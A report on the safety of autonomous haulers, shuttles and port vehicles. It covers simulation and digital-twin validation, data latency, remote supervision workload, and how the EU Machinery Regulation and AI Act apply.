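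The team recorded which path each hauler was on, how far apart the two were and how fast each was travelling. They had already built geofences into the simulator, but the account of the runs doesn't mention any, so it provides no evidence that one would have stopped hauler 1 from entering the track. The obvious next test would have been to repeat the second fault with the geofences switched on.

The collision supports the project's main claim. Both haulers had working collision avoidance, but hauler 1 was on a fast path with another machine coming towards it and had too little time to brake. The track allowed up to three haulers at once, so limiting the number of vehicles would not have kept hauler 1 out, and the track also needed a rule about direction of travel.

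The speeds in the model make it hard to judge how realistic the collision was. The project lists them in metres per second and gives the fast paths a value of 50, which would be 180 km/h. The figures are probably in km/h, since the loading zone's limit is 20 km/h. With a half-second delay and braking at an assumed 3 m/s², a hauler stops from 50 km/h in about 39 metres, so two haulers driving towards each other need about 78 metres between them. At 50 metres per second they would need almost 900. If the simulator really used the higher speeds, the run is very weak evidence about a real quarry.

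Both faulty missions also appear to break the simple rule that each path must begin where the previous one ended. The server could check this before sending a mission, and the hauler could check it again on receipt. The check would not catch a mission that is continuous but wrong, such as one that sends a hauler to a loading point where people are repairing the conveyor. The first fault shows how a wrong route can endanger people. The hauler left its planned route, and although nobody was working on the new one and the run ended safely, the team notes that it could have caused an accident if someone had been there.

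### What the simulator left out

Volvo's electric quarry was a real site, but the project tested its safety measures only in simulation. The team reports that the results met its coarse requirements for accuracy and precision, but it gives no figures and does not compare a simulated hauler with a real one. It planned to try the geofences on real machines after more detailed evaluation.

A simulator can surprise the people who build it. The Petri net reached a state that nobody had planned, because the messages and delays in it could combine in ways the team had not foreseen. But a simulation can only combine what its authors have put in. The published quarry runs contained two haulers, a fixed set of paths and wrong missions. They could not have reproduced the following incidents from the mines:

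- The slide on a wet road at Jimblebar needs a model of how tyres grip.
- The trucks that drove off as operators boarded need people on foot, and commands that resume after a stop.
- The collision with the water cart needs a human driver who does not know about a new junction.

The project had the equipment to test the water cart case. The team could have put a trained driver in the linked loader simulator, changed a hauler's route without warning, and measured how soon the driver noticed. Unlike a script, the driver might also have done something the team had not thought of. AAIP writes that the simulators revealed additional hazards but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether they were new kinds of hazard or variations on the old ones.

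The project also tried to keep the safety case up to date. It attached contracts to the case, each guaranteeing a behaviour as long as certain assumptions hold. For example, a contract might guarantee that a hauler stays below 20 km/h in the loading zone, assuming that its speed sensor works. Software compares the contracts with data from the site, and when the two differ it can revise the contracts and the wording of the safety case. This would help operators notice that an argument no longer holds. But rewriting the argument doesn't make the site safer, and a person with the authority to stop the haulers should decide whether work may continue in the meantime.

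### Checking a simulator against reality

Researchers at Tallinn University of Technology have gone further in comparing a simulation with a real vehicle. They use iseAuto, a small driverless shuttle that runs on the university's campus. *Autonomous Vehicle for Industry 5.0* (Sell, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a digital twin of such a shuttle and its surroundings, with industrial sites in mind.

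*Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins* (2024), by Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues, describes testing a shuttle in a simulated campus. The team first photographs the campus from three angles with a drone, and software turns the overlapping pictures into a cloud of points and then a three-dimensional scene. The shuttle has three models, with a plain box for calculating collisions, a more detailed shape for reflecting the simulated laser pulses, and the most detailed one for its appearance. The team then generates test scenarios, runs them and analyses the results.

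The clearest difference from the Swedish project is in the scenarios. The Swedish team wrote two faults by hand, whereas the Tallinn team describes a situation in general terms, such as a car parked in front of the shuttle, and software places versions of it all over the campus map. Most of these versions will be harmless. *A Two-Layered Approach for the Validation of an Operational Autonomous Shuttle* describes a method in which a quick, simple simulator first finds the scenarios that endanger the shuttle, and a detailed one then runs only those. Generating scenarios this way covers many more cases than writing a few by hand, although a person still chooses what varies.

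The team can run the shuttle's software in a virtual world or connect real controllers to the simulation. Engineers can then switch off a simulated steering unit, for example, to see how the rest of the vehicle responds. Sell and colleagues report that Volvo Autonomous Solutions, the Volvo Group business that sells driverless transport, now tests both ways on an internal platform with digital twins of its sites and machines.

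Some of the checks called validation test the shuttle, not the simulator. The exact position of every simulated object is known, so Pikner and colleagues can count how many objects the shuttle's software detects within 10 metres, between 10 and 20, and so on. They can also add errors to the satellite positioning and measure how far the shuttle strays. These results are useful only if the simulated sensors behave like real ones, which the checks can't establish.

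To test the simulator, the team has to give the real vehicle and its model the same input and compare their behaviour. According to Roboticlab, the Tallinn programme reruns simulated cases on a test track, compares the simulated and real behaviour over time, and uses the differences to correct the digital twin and to set limits on where the shuttle may operate. Pikner and colleagues treat a difference as a sign of a possible fault in the vehicle, but the model may be wrong instead, and engineers need repeated runs to tell which.

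Suppose a simulated hauler brakes at 3 m/s² but the real one manages only 2.1 on a wet road, about the rate at which the haul truck in British Columbia slid to a stop. From 30 km/h, their braking distances are 11.6 and 16.5 metres. Any test in which the simulated hauler stopped with less than 5 metres to spare would have ended in a collision at the quarry. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this false confidence. A simulator harsher than reality produces false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that the vehicle doesn't have.

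Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driverless vehicle testing. Although 94 per cent reported some way of measuring the gap or validating a remedy, only 61 studies used more than one type of measure, for example how closely simulated sensors matched real ones and whether the vehicle collided. They point out that making a simulation more realistic doesn't by itself show that a vehicle would pass and fail the same tests in simulation and in reality. An operator should therefore compare the pass and fail results as well as the measurements.

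Sell and colleagues write that their digital twin became more accurate with data from shuttle pilots, including one at the Port of Tallinn, and from Volvo's driverless freight projects, but they give no accuracy figures from before or after. According to *Mind the Gap!* (2021), the makers of an earlier twin of a driverless truck in a closed distribution centre did not test whether it reproduced real failures.

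A closed site makes it manageable to compare the simulation with real driving. The simulated quarry had 19 paths, so an operator could drive a real hauler over every one, empty and loaded, in 38 runs, then repeat them on wet ground. Keeping the results valid would be harder, because the loading points move as the haulers take the rock away. A model that matched the quarry in spring may have the wrong routes and slopes by summer.

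## Live digital twins in container terminals

A live digital twin is a model of the terminal that runs while the real vehicles are driving and uses their position reports to stay up to date. Software or a supervisor uses the model to close a lane, reroute traffic or stop a vehicle. The simulators built for Volvo's quarry and the Tallinn shuttle, by contrast, run separately from the working site, so engineers can pause them, repeat a run or let two vehicles crash. How far a safety case can rely on a live twin depends on how old and how complete its data are.

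### One trip round the loop

Suppose an AGV is carrying a container from the quay to the stack while a technician repairs another AGV two lanes away. The twin goes through four steps, over and over:

1. **Reporting.** The AGV sends its position, speed and job status, and the cranes send theirs. The gate to the AGV area reports that someone has opened it. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Forms of Container Terminal Process Automation* lists satellite positioning and radio tags as typical sources of position data.
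2. **Updating.** Software matches each report to an object in the model and moves the object. The terminal operating system adds which container the AGV is carrying and where it has to go.
3. **Checking.** Software compares the AGV's position with its planned path, and the path with the zone closed around the technician and the paths of other vehicles.
4. **Acting.** The control software reroutes the AGV or withholds the next stretch of lane, or a supervisor sees an alarm and stops the vehicle.

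One way to check for conflicts is to calculate the time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. Two trucks 50 metres apart, driving towards each other at 30 km/h each, will meet in 3 seconds. *CD-TWINSAFE* (Khaled, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working system that uses this measure for a road car. A camera on the car detects vehicles ahead, and a 4G link carries the results to a digital twin, a replica of the scene in a game engine. A person drives the car, so the twin only has to warn them. It rates the situation as safe, hazardous or dangerous and sends the rating to a display in the car. In a test, the display changed to dangerous when a vehicle ahead slowed down, then back to safe once the car had avoided it.

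Terminals also store the data for later use. Port Technology's *Digital Twins and AI for Container Terminals* (2022) describes replaying a past shift to find bottlenecks and simulating the coming hours from the terminal's present state. A replay would also help investigate a near miss, if the twin had recorded everything that was there.

### Which terminals run such a loop

Many systems called digital twins lack the two-way link defined at the start. *Digital Twins in the Context of Seaports and Terminal Facilities* (Neugebauer, Heilig and Voß, 2024) reports a review of 141 papers and interviews with people at seven ports. It defines a "strict" twin as one that has this two-way link and supports decisions, although a person may review a decision before the system applies it. Fewer than a quarter of the papers proposed a strict twin. Nearly 40 per cent described a one-way digital shadow, and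 most of the others described a manually updated model or no twin at all.

The ports were further along than the papers. Half of the ports surveyed had a strict twin, and the others had at least a shadow. The study covered only seven ports, though, and its labels are inconsistent. Its table lists Singapore as a twin and Antwerp-Bruges as a shadow, but the text describes Singapore's system as lacking live data and Antwerp-Bruges's as a strict twin.

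Phase IV of Shanghai's Yangshan port, which opened in 2017, has one of the best-described live twins. One control system dispatches 155 AGVs, 29 quay cranes and 121 yard cranes, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency* (2026), and conventional trucks use a separate level. Shanghai Maritime University developed the twin, which shows the position of every vehicle and crane in near real time and raises alerts. Neugebauer and colleagues consider it a digital twin in the strict sense because changes in the model carry over to the terminal. They do not report how often it refreshes, what triggers an alert or whether it can stop an AGV.

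Yangshan's twin gets most of its data from the equipment control system, which also commands the AGVs. The twin is therefore a poor independent check on that system. If the control system has the wrong position for an AGV, the twin will show the same error. PierNext's *Digital Twins, the Cornerstone of China's Port Strategy* also lists sensors among the data sources, but does not specify what they detect.

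At Tuas in Singapore, "digital twin" has meant several things. Singapore Polytechnic's *'Digital twin' to test upcoming Tuas mega port's design* (2018) uses it for simulations to test the layout before the port opened. DredgeWire's *Largest automated port will handle 65 million containers per year* describes a live twin, which staff at a command centre use on screens to watch and remotely operate vehicles and cranes. More than 200 AGVs read transponders in the ground and share their positions in real time. In Maritime Gateway's *PSA's vision for a smarter and more resilient port ecosystem*, an executive of PSA, the port's operator, puts more emphasis on using equipment data to predict maintenance needs.

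In Rotterdam, APM Terminals uses the term "digital twin" for software that emulates its Maasvlakte II terminal, so that new operators can train and engineers can test changes without disturbing the real one. The terminal also needs live positions to control its AGVs, but the company doesn't call that system a twin. Neugebauer and colleagues list Rotterdam as having a strict digital twin of its container terminal processes, but they relied on published literature there and did no interview.

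| Step | Yangshan Phase IV | Tuas | Maasvlakte II (emulation software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles report positions | Live | Live | Simulated |
| Model updates | Live | Live | Simulated |
| Software checks for trouble | Live alerts, rules unpublished | Unpublished | Only on simulated traffic |
| Software or a person acts | Software dispatches the vehicles | Staff can operate vehicles remotely | Trainees and engineers practise |

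### How old the picture is

A truck at 30 km/h moves 8.3 metres a second. If the twin refreshes the truck's position once a second and each report takes half a second to arrive, the position on the screen is 1.5 seconds old just before an update, and the truck may be 12.5 metres further on. If two trucks are approaching each other at that speed, the gap between them may be 25 metres shorter than it looks. The trucks in the earlier example would then be 25 metres apart instead of 50, and would meet in 1.5 seconds.

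More accurate positioning doesn't stop a digital twin's data from going out of date. Neugebauer and colleagues describe a steel terminal in Bremen that locates its forklifts to within 3 centimetres. A forklift at 10 km/h covers that distance in about a hundredth of a second, so the age of the measurement soon matters more than its accuracy.

A faster network may not help much either. Khaled and colleagues measured an average delay of 38 milliseconds on their 4G link and a maximum of 187, with 2.8 per cent of messages lost. At 30 km/h, a truck travels 0.3 metres during the average delay and 1.6 metres during the longest. But their satellite receiver supplied a new position only once a second, and the truck can travel another 8.3 metres between updates.

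The same arithmetic applies to a 5G trial at PSA's Pasir Panjang terminal in Singapore. PSA gives its AGVs extra room to allow for delays on the 4G network, according to *PSA makes waves in the future of maritime operations* (2022), published by Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA. In the trial, 5G halved the minimum delay to 10 milliseconds. An AGV at 25 km/h, the top speed at Tuas, travels 7 centimetres in the 10 milliseconds saved, so the shorter delay frees very little of the yard. More frequent instructions or shorter worst-case delays could save more space, but IMDA gives only the minimum delay, and a safety margin has to cover the longest.

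Software can partly correct for old data by assuming that each vehicle has kept its last speed and direction. This works well for a truck driving steadily. If the truck began braking at 3 m/s² just after its last report, the software would place it 3.4 metres too far ahead after 1.5 seconds, and a truck behind it would have that much less room than the screen showed. People are harder to predict, since a worker standing beside a lane can walk 2 metres in 1.5 seconds and be in the middle of it.

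### What has to stay on the vehicle

Stopping for a person is the clearest example of a task a twin can't take over. The table compares three ways of stopping a truck from 30 km/h with braking at 3 m/s². The calculations use a picture that is 1.5 seconds old, 0.2 seconds for the software to find the conflict and 0.5 seconds for the command to reach the truck. The supervisor's case adds 5 seconds to notice and decide, which is optimistic for someone watching many vehicles.

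| Who or what orders the stop | Delay before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| The truck's own sensors and software | 0.5 s | 15.7 m |
| Software using the twin | 2.2 s | 29.9 m |
| A supervisor watching the twin | 7.2 s | 71.6 m |

The twin may still help when site sensors detect someone the truck's sensors can't, as in the parcel depot, but only while the radio link works. The truck also has to keep to its lane and speed limit by itself, and stop when the link fails.

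A twin is well suited to tasks that can wait several seconds or minutes for a response. It can spread traffic across lanes, because the control system reserves lanes before vehicles reach them. It can also raise an alarm when a gate has been open for a minute or an AGV keeps drifting to one side.

A live digital twin can be used to close a zone, as long as the procedure doesn't depend on the twin's picture being up to date. The software first stops sending vehicles into the zone, then waits until every vehicle inside has confirmed that it has left or that it has stopped and will stay stopped. The gate unlocks for the technician only after that. A delay of 1.5 seconds makes the technician wait slightly longer but doesn't put anyone in danger. If the software unlocked the gate as soon as the zone looked empty on the screen, the same delay could be fatal.

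Some ports are giving vehicles more control over their own driving. Singapore's Ministry of Transport says in *Automated & autonomous vehicles* that the AGVs in the first phase of Tuas follow fixed tracks, but vehicles in later phases will use several sensors to respond to their surroundings and will be able to work in mixed traffic. Tianjin chose trucks with their own driving system over AGVs. Huawei, which developed that system with the port, says that network delays and lost messages can cause congestion even among advanced AGVs. Huawei has a commercial interest in this claim, but the arithmetic above supports keeping urgent decisions on board.

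### Ways the picture can be wrong

A digital twin contains only what has been reported to it. A technician without a radio tag or a twistlock lying in a lane may be missing from a scene that otherwise looks complete. Khaled and colleagues trained their detector to recognise only cars and pedestrians, so it would not detect a fallen container. They also warn that glare, shadow or low light can make it miss objects, and that its distance measurements are reliable only up to about 15 metres. A truck needs roughly that distance to stop from 30 km/h.

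The map can be out of date. In the water cart accident at Jimblebar, the software contained a junction that nobody had marked on the ground. In a terminal, a crew might move a barrier or repaint a lane before anyone updates the model. A supervisor who then closed "lane 12" on the screen could protect the wrong strip of ground. The technician could prevent this by reading out a number fixed to the ground at the entrance for the supervisor to check against the model.

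If a twin keeps showing an AGV's last reported position after data is lost, a moving vehicle can look as if it has broken down. At 25 km/h, the AGV could be 69 metres away after ten seconds without a report. Khaled and colleagues' twin instead removes any object that stops receiving updates, so the road can look empty when the camera briefly misses a vehicle. It is safer to mark the vehicle's position as unknown and block a stretch of lane that grows with time. After 3 seconds at 25 km/h, that stretch would extend 21 metres beyond the last position.

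A live display can also mislead when a lost connection returns. The messaging system at Tuas delivers data in order even after temporary disconnections, according to The Edge Singapore. This keeps the records complete, but a live display that worked through the backlog in order would show where the vehicles had been before showing where they are. The display should skip to the latest report and leave the older ones for the replay.

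A supervisor who gets too many alarms can miss the one that matters. If each of Yangshan's 155 AGVs set off one alarm an hour, a supervisor would get one every 23 seconds. If one alarm in a thousand were serious, it would come about once every six and a half hours, among a thousand that the supervisor had learned to dismiss. Old data adds to the false alarms, because the software has to allow for the uncertainty by raising an alarm when two vehicles are still far apart, and most of those pairs would have passed safely.

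### How many vehicles one person can supervise

One person can safely monitor up to five self-driving vehicles, according to research led by Coventry University (Moran, 2025, *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?*). Stewart Birrell, a professor there, said that five keeps operations efficient "without overwhelming the human operator" (IoT M2M Council, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*). Operators found clear, timely messages helpful but too many distracting (Mechtraveller, *How many autonomous vehicles can one person safely monitor remotely?*).

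The research concerned services such as driverless buses, delivery vehicles and robotaxis. AGVs in a fenced yard follow reserved lanes and meet no cyclists, so one person can probably watch more of them. Researchers using a simulator with heavy trucks considered ten at once feasible under those conditions. A single number is unlikely to suit every site, because the workload depends on how often vehicles need help and what kind.

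A supervisor who takes over one of five vehicles leaves the other four unwatched, and afterwards needs time to work out what they have been doing. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, examines how many extra operators are needed when one vehicle requires a takeover.

Laboratory results may also understate the workload. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a test where participants handled incidents with automated vehicles while doing a separate memory task. The measured workload is a lower limit, partly because the two tasks used different senses and so interfered less with each other. The upper limit is unknown. Driving a vehicle remotely is probably at least as demanding as assisting it.

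If each supervisor watched five AGVs, Yangshan would need 31 supervisors on every shift. A terminal could instead have people respond only when a vehicle needs help. If each AGV needed help once in ten hours and each call took five minutes, the calls would add up to 78 minutes of work an hour. Two people could just about manage that if the calls were evenly spaced, but some would overlap. Neither Yangshan nor Tuas appears to have published how many people supervise its vehicles or how often they intervene.

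A restart may be the hardest moment for supervisors. A network failure could stop all 155 AGVs at once, and the mine incidents showed the danger of letting machines resume without checking who is nearby. If checking each AGV took two minutes, one person would need more than five hours, and five people about an hour. With ships waiting, supervisors would be strongly tempted to release the whole fleet with one command. An operator could reduce the work by dividing the yard into fenced areas and checking each area for people, instead of checking around each AGV.

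PSA's 5G trial raised the number of yard cranes per remote operator from three to six, according to IMDA. This result is for cranes, and IMDA does not report how the increase affected operators' workload or errors.

### When the twin needs its own safety case

*Digital Twins for Ports* (Klar, Fredriksson and Angelakis, 2023) sets out six levels of maturity, from capturing the site's shape, through live synchronisation, to interaction and finally autonomy. A twin may need safety assurance before it starts to send commands, because a display alone can cause an accident. If a supervisor sees an empty lane on the screen and tells a technician to go in, the technician's safety depends on the display being correct.

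A better test is whether someone could be hurt if the twin were wrong or silent and nothing else would prevent it. The answer depends on how the terminal uses the twin:

| Use | What happens if the twin is wrong | Safety function? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning traffic, while a separate system enforces the lane reservations | Queues and delays | No |
| Finding a broken-down AGV, behind a gate with an independent interlock | The technician looks in the wrong place | No |
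| Alerting a supervisor to a person in a lane, when the safety case counts on the alert | Nobody stops the vehicles | Yes |
| Keeping vehicles out of a zone where people are working | A vehicle drives into the zone | Yes |

The last two uses need a demanding standard. Under ISO 3691-4, an AGV's person detection must reach Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A closed zone that protects a technician in place of that detection would need a comparable level of reliability. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this from experience alone would require running the twin for 3 million hours, or more than 340 years, without such a failure, so the evidence has to come mainly from the design.

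A safety engineer would struggle to show that a whole digital twin fails less than once in a million hours, because it can contain so much general-purpose software. Yangshan's twin, for example, uses a game engine for its 3D view, and staff can open it in a web browser. These choices are sensible for a display, but it would be easier to give the job of closing zones to a small separate controller that can only close zones, release them and stop vehicles. The twin would show the controller's actions but could not cancel them. Auckland's port similarly ran its geofence on a different system from the one that drove its straddle carriers.

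A small error in a formula can disable a collision warning. Khaled and colleagues' formula for time to collision subtracts the speed of the vehicle ahead from the car's own speed, and sets the time to infinity whenever the result is positive. Taken literally, this would give the car no warning when it was catching up with the vehicle in front. It is probably a misprint, since the warnings worked in the test. The same error in a terminal's code would silence the alarms for vehicles catching up with others, while the display still looked normal.

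The twin's data need checking as well as its code. In *Research on Digital Twin Data Modeling and Evaluation Method* (2023), Xu, Chang and colleagues propose a way to calculate whether a terminal's data are good enough for its twin to work. Klar and colleagues note that faulty devices and poor calibration cause missing or abnormal readings. Neugebauer and colleagues found that few authors discuss the risks of twins in ports. Those few mention unreliable sensors, poor data and hacking.

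Updates raise the same problem as at Auckland, where a change to one program could affect another. *Digital Twin-Assisted Controlling of AGVs in Flexible Manufacturing Environments* (2021) proposes automatically generating a factory's twin as a graph that the system uses to control the AGVs. This saves time whenever the layout changes, but each new graph is a new version of the software that directs the vehicles. A missing link in the graph does little harm if it only forces a detour, but an extra link could send an AGV through a place where people work. Someone should therefore compare each new graph with the real floor before the vehicles use it.

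Operators can test the twin by introducing faults on purpose. They could freeze one AGV's reports, delay another's or place a dummy in a closed lane, then measure how long the software takes to raise an alarm and whether the supervisor responds. If the twin detected all 300 faults in a test, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of missed faults below 1 in 100. That limit would be good enough if the twin only helps supervisors, but not if it replaces a fence.

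## EU machinery law and the remote supervisor

Terminal operators and their suppliers have so far decided what a supervisor sees and which orders the supervisor may give. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will restrict these choices. It replaces a 2006 directive that did not mention autonomous vehicles or their supervisors. Unlike the directive, which member states had to write into national law, the regulation applies directly.

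The regulation governs how makers design and build machines, while member states still set the rules on how employers use them. Before selling a machine, the maker must assess its risks, meet the safety requirements in Annex III, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. The maker must also keep a technical file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. Nobody has to publish the file, so outsiders may learn as little about a fleet's safety as they do at Felixstowe.

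The new requirements don't reach back to machines already in service, such as the AGVs in Rotterdam and Hamburg, unless someone modifies them substantially.

### What the supervisor may see and order

Section 3.1.1 of Annex III defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". A truck that relies on someone watching a screen to stop it in time therefore doesn't qualify. The supervisor is responsible for watching over an autonomous machine and uses a "supervisory function", which is "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that delivers information and alerts and accepts "limited orders".

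| Question | Rule in Annex III | On a driverless terminal tractor |
|---|---|---|
| What must the supervisor see? | "a complete and accurate view of the operation, movement and safe positioning" (3.2.4) | The tractor, its surroundings and any alert that calls for action |
| What may the supervisor order? | Stop, start, or a move to "a safe position and a safe state" (3.2.4) | Pull out of a junction and park, but not carry on with the next job by remote steering |
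| What if the supervisory function is inactive? | "the machinery shall not be able to operate" (3.2.4) | The tractor stops and stays stopped |
| What must the machine do without the supervisor? | "perform the safety functions by itself", even when carrying out an order (3.3) | Refuse to start if someone is standing in front |

The supervisor may see the machine "directly or indirectly", so camera images are acceptable. A live digital twin built only from position reports probably isn't enough, because it wouldn't show people without radio tags.

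The limits on the orders a supervisor can give separate supervising from driving. Under the regulation, anyone responsible for moving a machine, including by remote control, is a driver. Remote-controlled machines must also stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. An EU port that wanted the remote-driving fallback used at the Port of Tyne would need to meet the rules for both supervision and remote control.

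Section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor's orders only when he or she can see the machine's movement and working area and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this condition, which makes sense for starting a tractor but also covers stopping, would require the system to ignore an order to stop a tractor whose camera had failed. The general rules on emergency stops don't solve this, because section 3.3.3 exempts the travelling function from them. A designer can avoid the problem by making the tractor stop by itself as soon as the view or a protective device fails.

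EU machinery law requires makers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", but it sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. The requirement favours supervisors who respond to alerts over supervisors who watch 20 tractors all shift. De Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, expects supervisors to remain part of the safety case for off-road machines because somebody has to step in when the machine fails. She proposes rating controllability in five levels, according to how well the machine recognises a hazard and whether it can respond in time, given how quickly a person could react. Her scale might suit closed sites better than ISO 26262, which bases controllability on a driver's reactions, but she acknowledges that the scale's effectiveness in design is still an open question.

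### When the link fails, and when it returns

A lost or faulty wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The European Union leaves the method to the maker and sets no time limit like the one second in VDA's valet parking rules. A tractor that has permanently lost its link must stop, because its supervisory function is no longer active. It is unclear how long an interruption may last before the function counts as inactive, so the maker must choose a limit and justify it in the risk assessment.

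The tractor's own safety functions must keep working in the meantime, but the tractor can't receive new information. With a ten-second limit, a tractor travelling at 30 km/h could drive 83 metres without learning that the control room had just closed the lane for a technician. But stopping at every missed message would also be risky in a shared lane.

Section 1.2.6 also requires that the machine not start unexpectedly on "re-establishment after an interruption". The driverless trucks at Christmas Creek and Goonyella did start unexpectedly after an interruption. A design that simply resumes its last command when the connection returns would be hard to defend if a person could be nearby.

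Under the regulation, restarting a machine normally requires someone to operate a control deliberately, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this "does not lead to a hazardous situation". The maker would need to show that the sensors cover every place where a person might be. The forklift at the Washington bottling plant would probably have failed that test. The rule is stricter after an emergency stop, when releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

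### Which law covers a terminal tractor

Suppose a port in the EU buys 20 driverless tractors from one firm and fleet software from another, and installs its own cameras at the junctions. It first has to establish whether machinery law covers the tractors. The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's approval law for road vehicles, but still applies to machinery mounted on them.

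The exclusion depends on the kind of vehicle, not on where it is driving. A delivery van built for the road stays outside machinery law even while it drives itself around a depot, so a European version of the parcel depot would have to rely on vehicle approval and workplace law. The position of terminal tractors is less clear, because road approval is optional for vehicles designed mainly for ports, quarries or building sites. A tractor without road approval is best treated as machinery, but one with it probably falls outside machinery law, so two tractors doing the same job in the same lane could come under different laws.

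### Who counts as the manufacturer

If one supplier delivered the whole system under its own name, that supplier would be the manufacturer. In the example, however, the port combines the parts itself. Under EU law, anyone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use is also a manufacturer. Machinery includes several machines arranged and controlled so that they "function as an integral whole".

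Under the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, units count as one combined machine if they have a common function and a common control system, and if each one's operation directly affects the others. Twenty tractors that only receive jobs from the same office might count as 20 separate machines, but a fleet whose software reserves lanes and crossings for each vehicle seems to meet all three conditions. The port would then have to assess the risks of the combined system, including its cameras if they can stop a tractor, and sign the declaration.

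Auckland's port carried the risk of integrating its straddle carriers with its own systems but had no such duty under New Zealand law. An EU port in the same position would have to finish its risk assessment before putting the system into service, though the assessment could still be poor.

A firm that converts an ordinary tractor to run without a driver also takes on the manufacturer's duties, unless the tractor's maker planned for the conversion. Removing the driver creates a new hazard, and the replacement sensors have to connect to the brakes.

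### Protecting people around the tractor

The manufacturer, whether that is the port or a supplier, then has to meet the detailed requirements. Several bear directly on a driverless tractor:

- Depending on the risk assessment, the tractor must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both. The AGVs in Rotterdam use the first method and Felixstowe's trucks the second. A fenced fleet that keeps running while technicians are inside would probably need both, and ISO 3691-4 likewise relaxes its requirements only where nobody can enter.
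- The brakes must be adequate for every load, speed, slope and ground condition that the manufacturer allows. A tractor that may carry 40 tonnes on a wet ramp therefore has to stop safely with 40 tonnes on a wet ramp.
- A steering failure must not affect safety, so the tractor needs a way to stop before it drifts into the next lane.
- The tractor must not endanger anyone on its way to an automatic charger.
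- The instructions must describe the areas where the tractor is meant to travel and work, and its danger zones. They need not state every condition in an ODD, but they give the operator a definite limit to check the site against.

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but an independent body has to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Union does not define that phrase, and it is unclear whether it includes a pedestrian detector that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. Makers of other devices that detect people may assess their own products only if they follow European standards covering all the relevant requirements. De Koning finds it unclear which standards a highly automated machine has to meet, which makes self-assessment difficult.

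### When a change to the site counts

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine becomes the manufacturer of the affected machine. The change can be physical or digital, but it counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. It must also create a hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires new protective devices tied into the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

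The test is whether the change requires new protection, so a port can't avoid the duty by leaving the protection out. The table applies the definition to a few changes at the example port. These classifications are interpretations, and an authority could disagree.

| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The port adds a lane within the area described in the instructions | Probably not | The manufacturer planned for new routes |
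| The port connects more cameras to a display | No | The safety control system stays the same |
| The port raises the speed limit from 20 to 30 km/h, beyond the manufacturer's limit | Probably | Stopping distance doubles from about 8 to 16 metres, so a scanner with a range of 10 metres is no longer enough |
| The port removes the fence and admits human drivers | Yes, if the tractors relied on the fence | They now need to detect people and vehicles |
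| The port starts stacking containers two high on the trailers | Probably | The tractors may need protection against tipping |

Many dangerous changes fall outside the definition. Resurfacing a yard with slippery asphalt or letting bushes grow into a tractor's path does not modify the tractor, so the operator has to deal with those hazards under workplace law. An unmarked new junction led to the water cart collision at Jimblebar, but the definition doesn't cover adding one if the manufacturer planned for new routes.

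### Farm machines on open land

Most of the closed sites in earlier sections could be fenced, but a farmer can rarely fence a whole field, so a driverless farm machine has to rely on detecting people. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) sets out what that detection should involve. KAN is a German commission in which employers, workers, government and accident insurers agree positions on safety standards. The paper uses the Machinery Regulation's definition of autonomous mobile machinery, although the regulation excludes tractors covered by the EU's separate approval law for farm tractors.

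KAN reasons that because the public can generally enter a machine's danger zones, the machine has to detect children and people with impairments as well as workers. It considers today's driver-assistance systems inadequate for this. It wants tests with dummies of adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, kneeling and lying down, which gives six combinations of size and posture. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent for each combination would take about 300 trials without a miss, or 1,800 in all, without varying the crop, light or weather.

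A tractor 2.5 metres wide that pulls an implement 6 metres wide sweeps an extra 1.75 metres on each side. Sensors that watch only the tractor's path would miss a child kneeling there. KAN wants the tractor's safety system to take the implement into account and prevent the tractor from moving off if the combination is unsafe.

KAN gives no detection rate, speed or distance, so a manufacturer must decide what "sufficiently reliably" means. Its criteria would still improve tests in mixed-traffic ports, where people also kneel and crouch. KAN also sees benefits in driverless farming, since at least half of accidents with manned machines happen when people climb on or off.

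### AI safeguards move into machinery law

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk AI, including AI used as a safety component in certain products. Under the original act, the maker of a tractor with an AI pedestrian detector would have had to meet those duties directly, as well as complying with machinery law. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to weaken and postpone some duties for industry (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026, *AI Act*, press release).

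*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, takes machinery out of the act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

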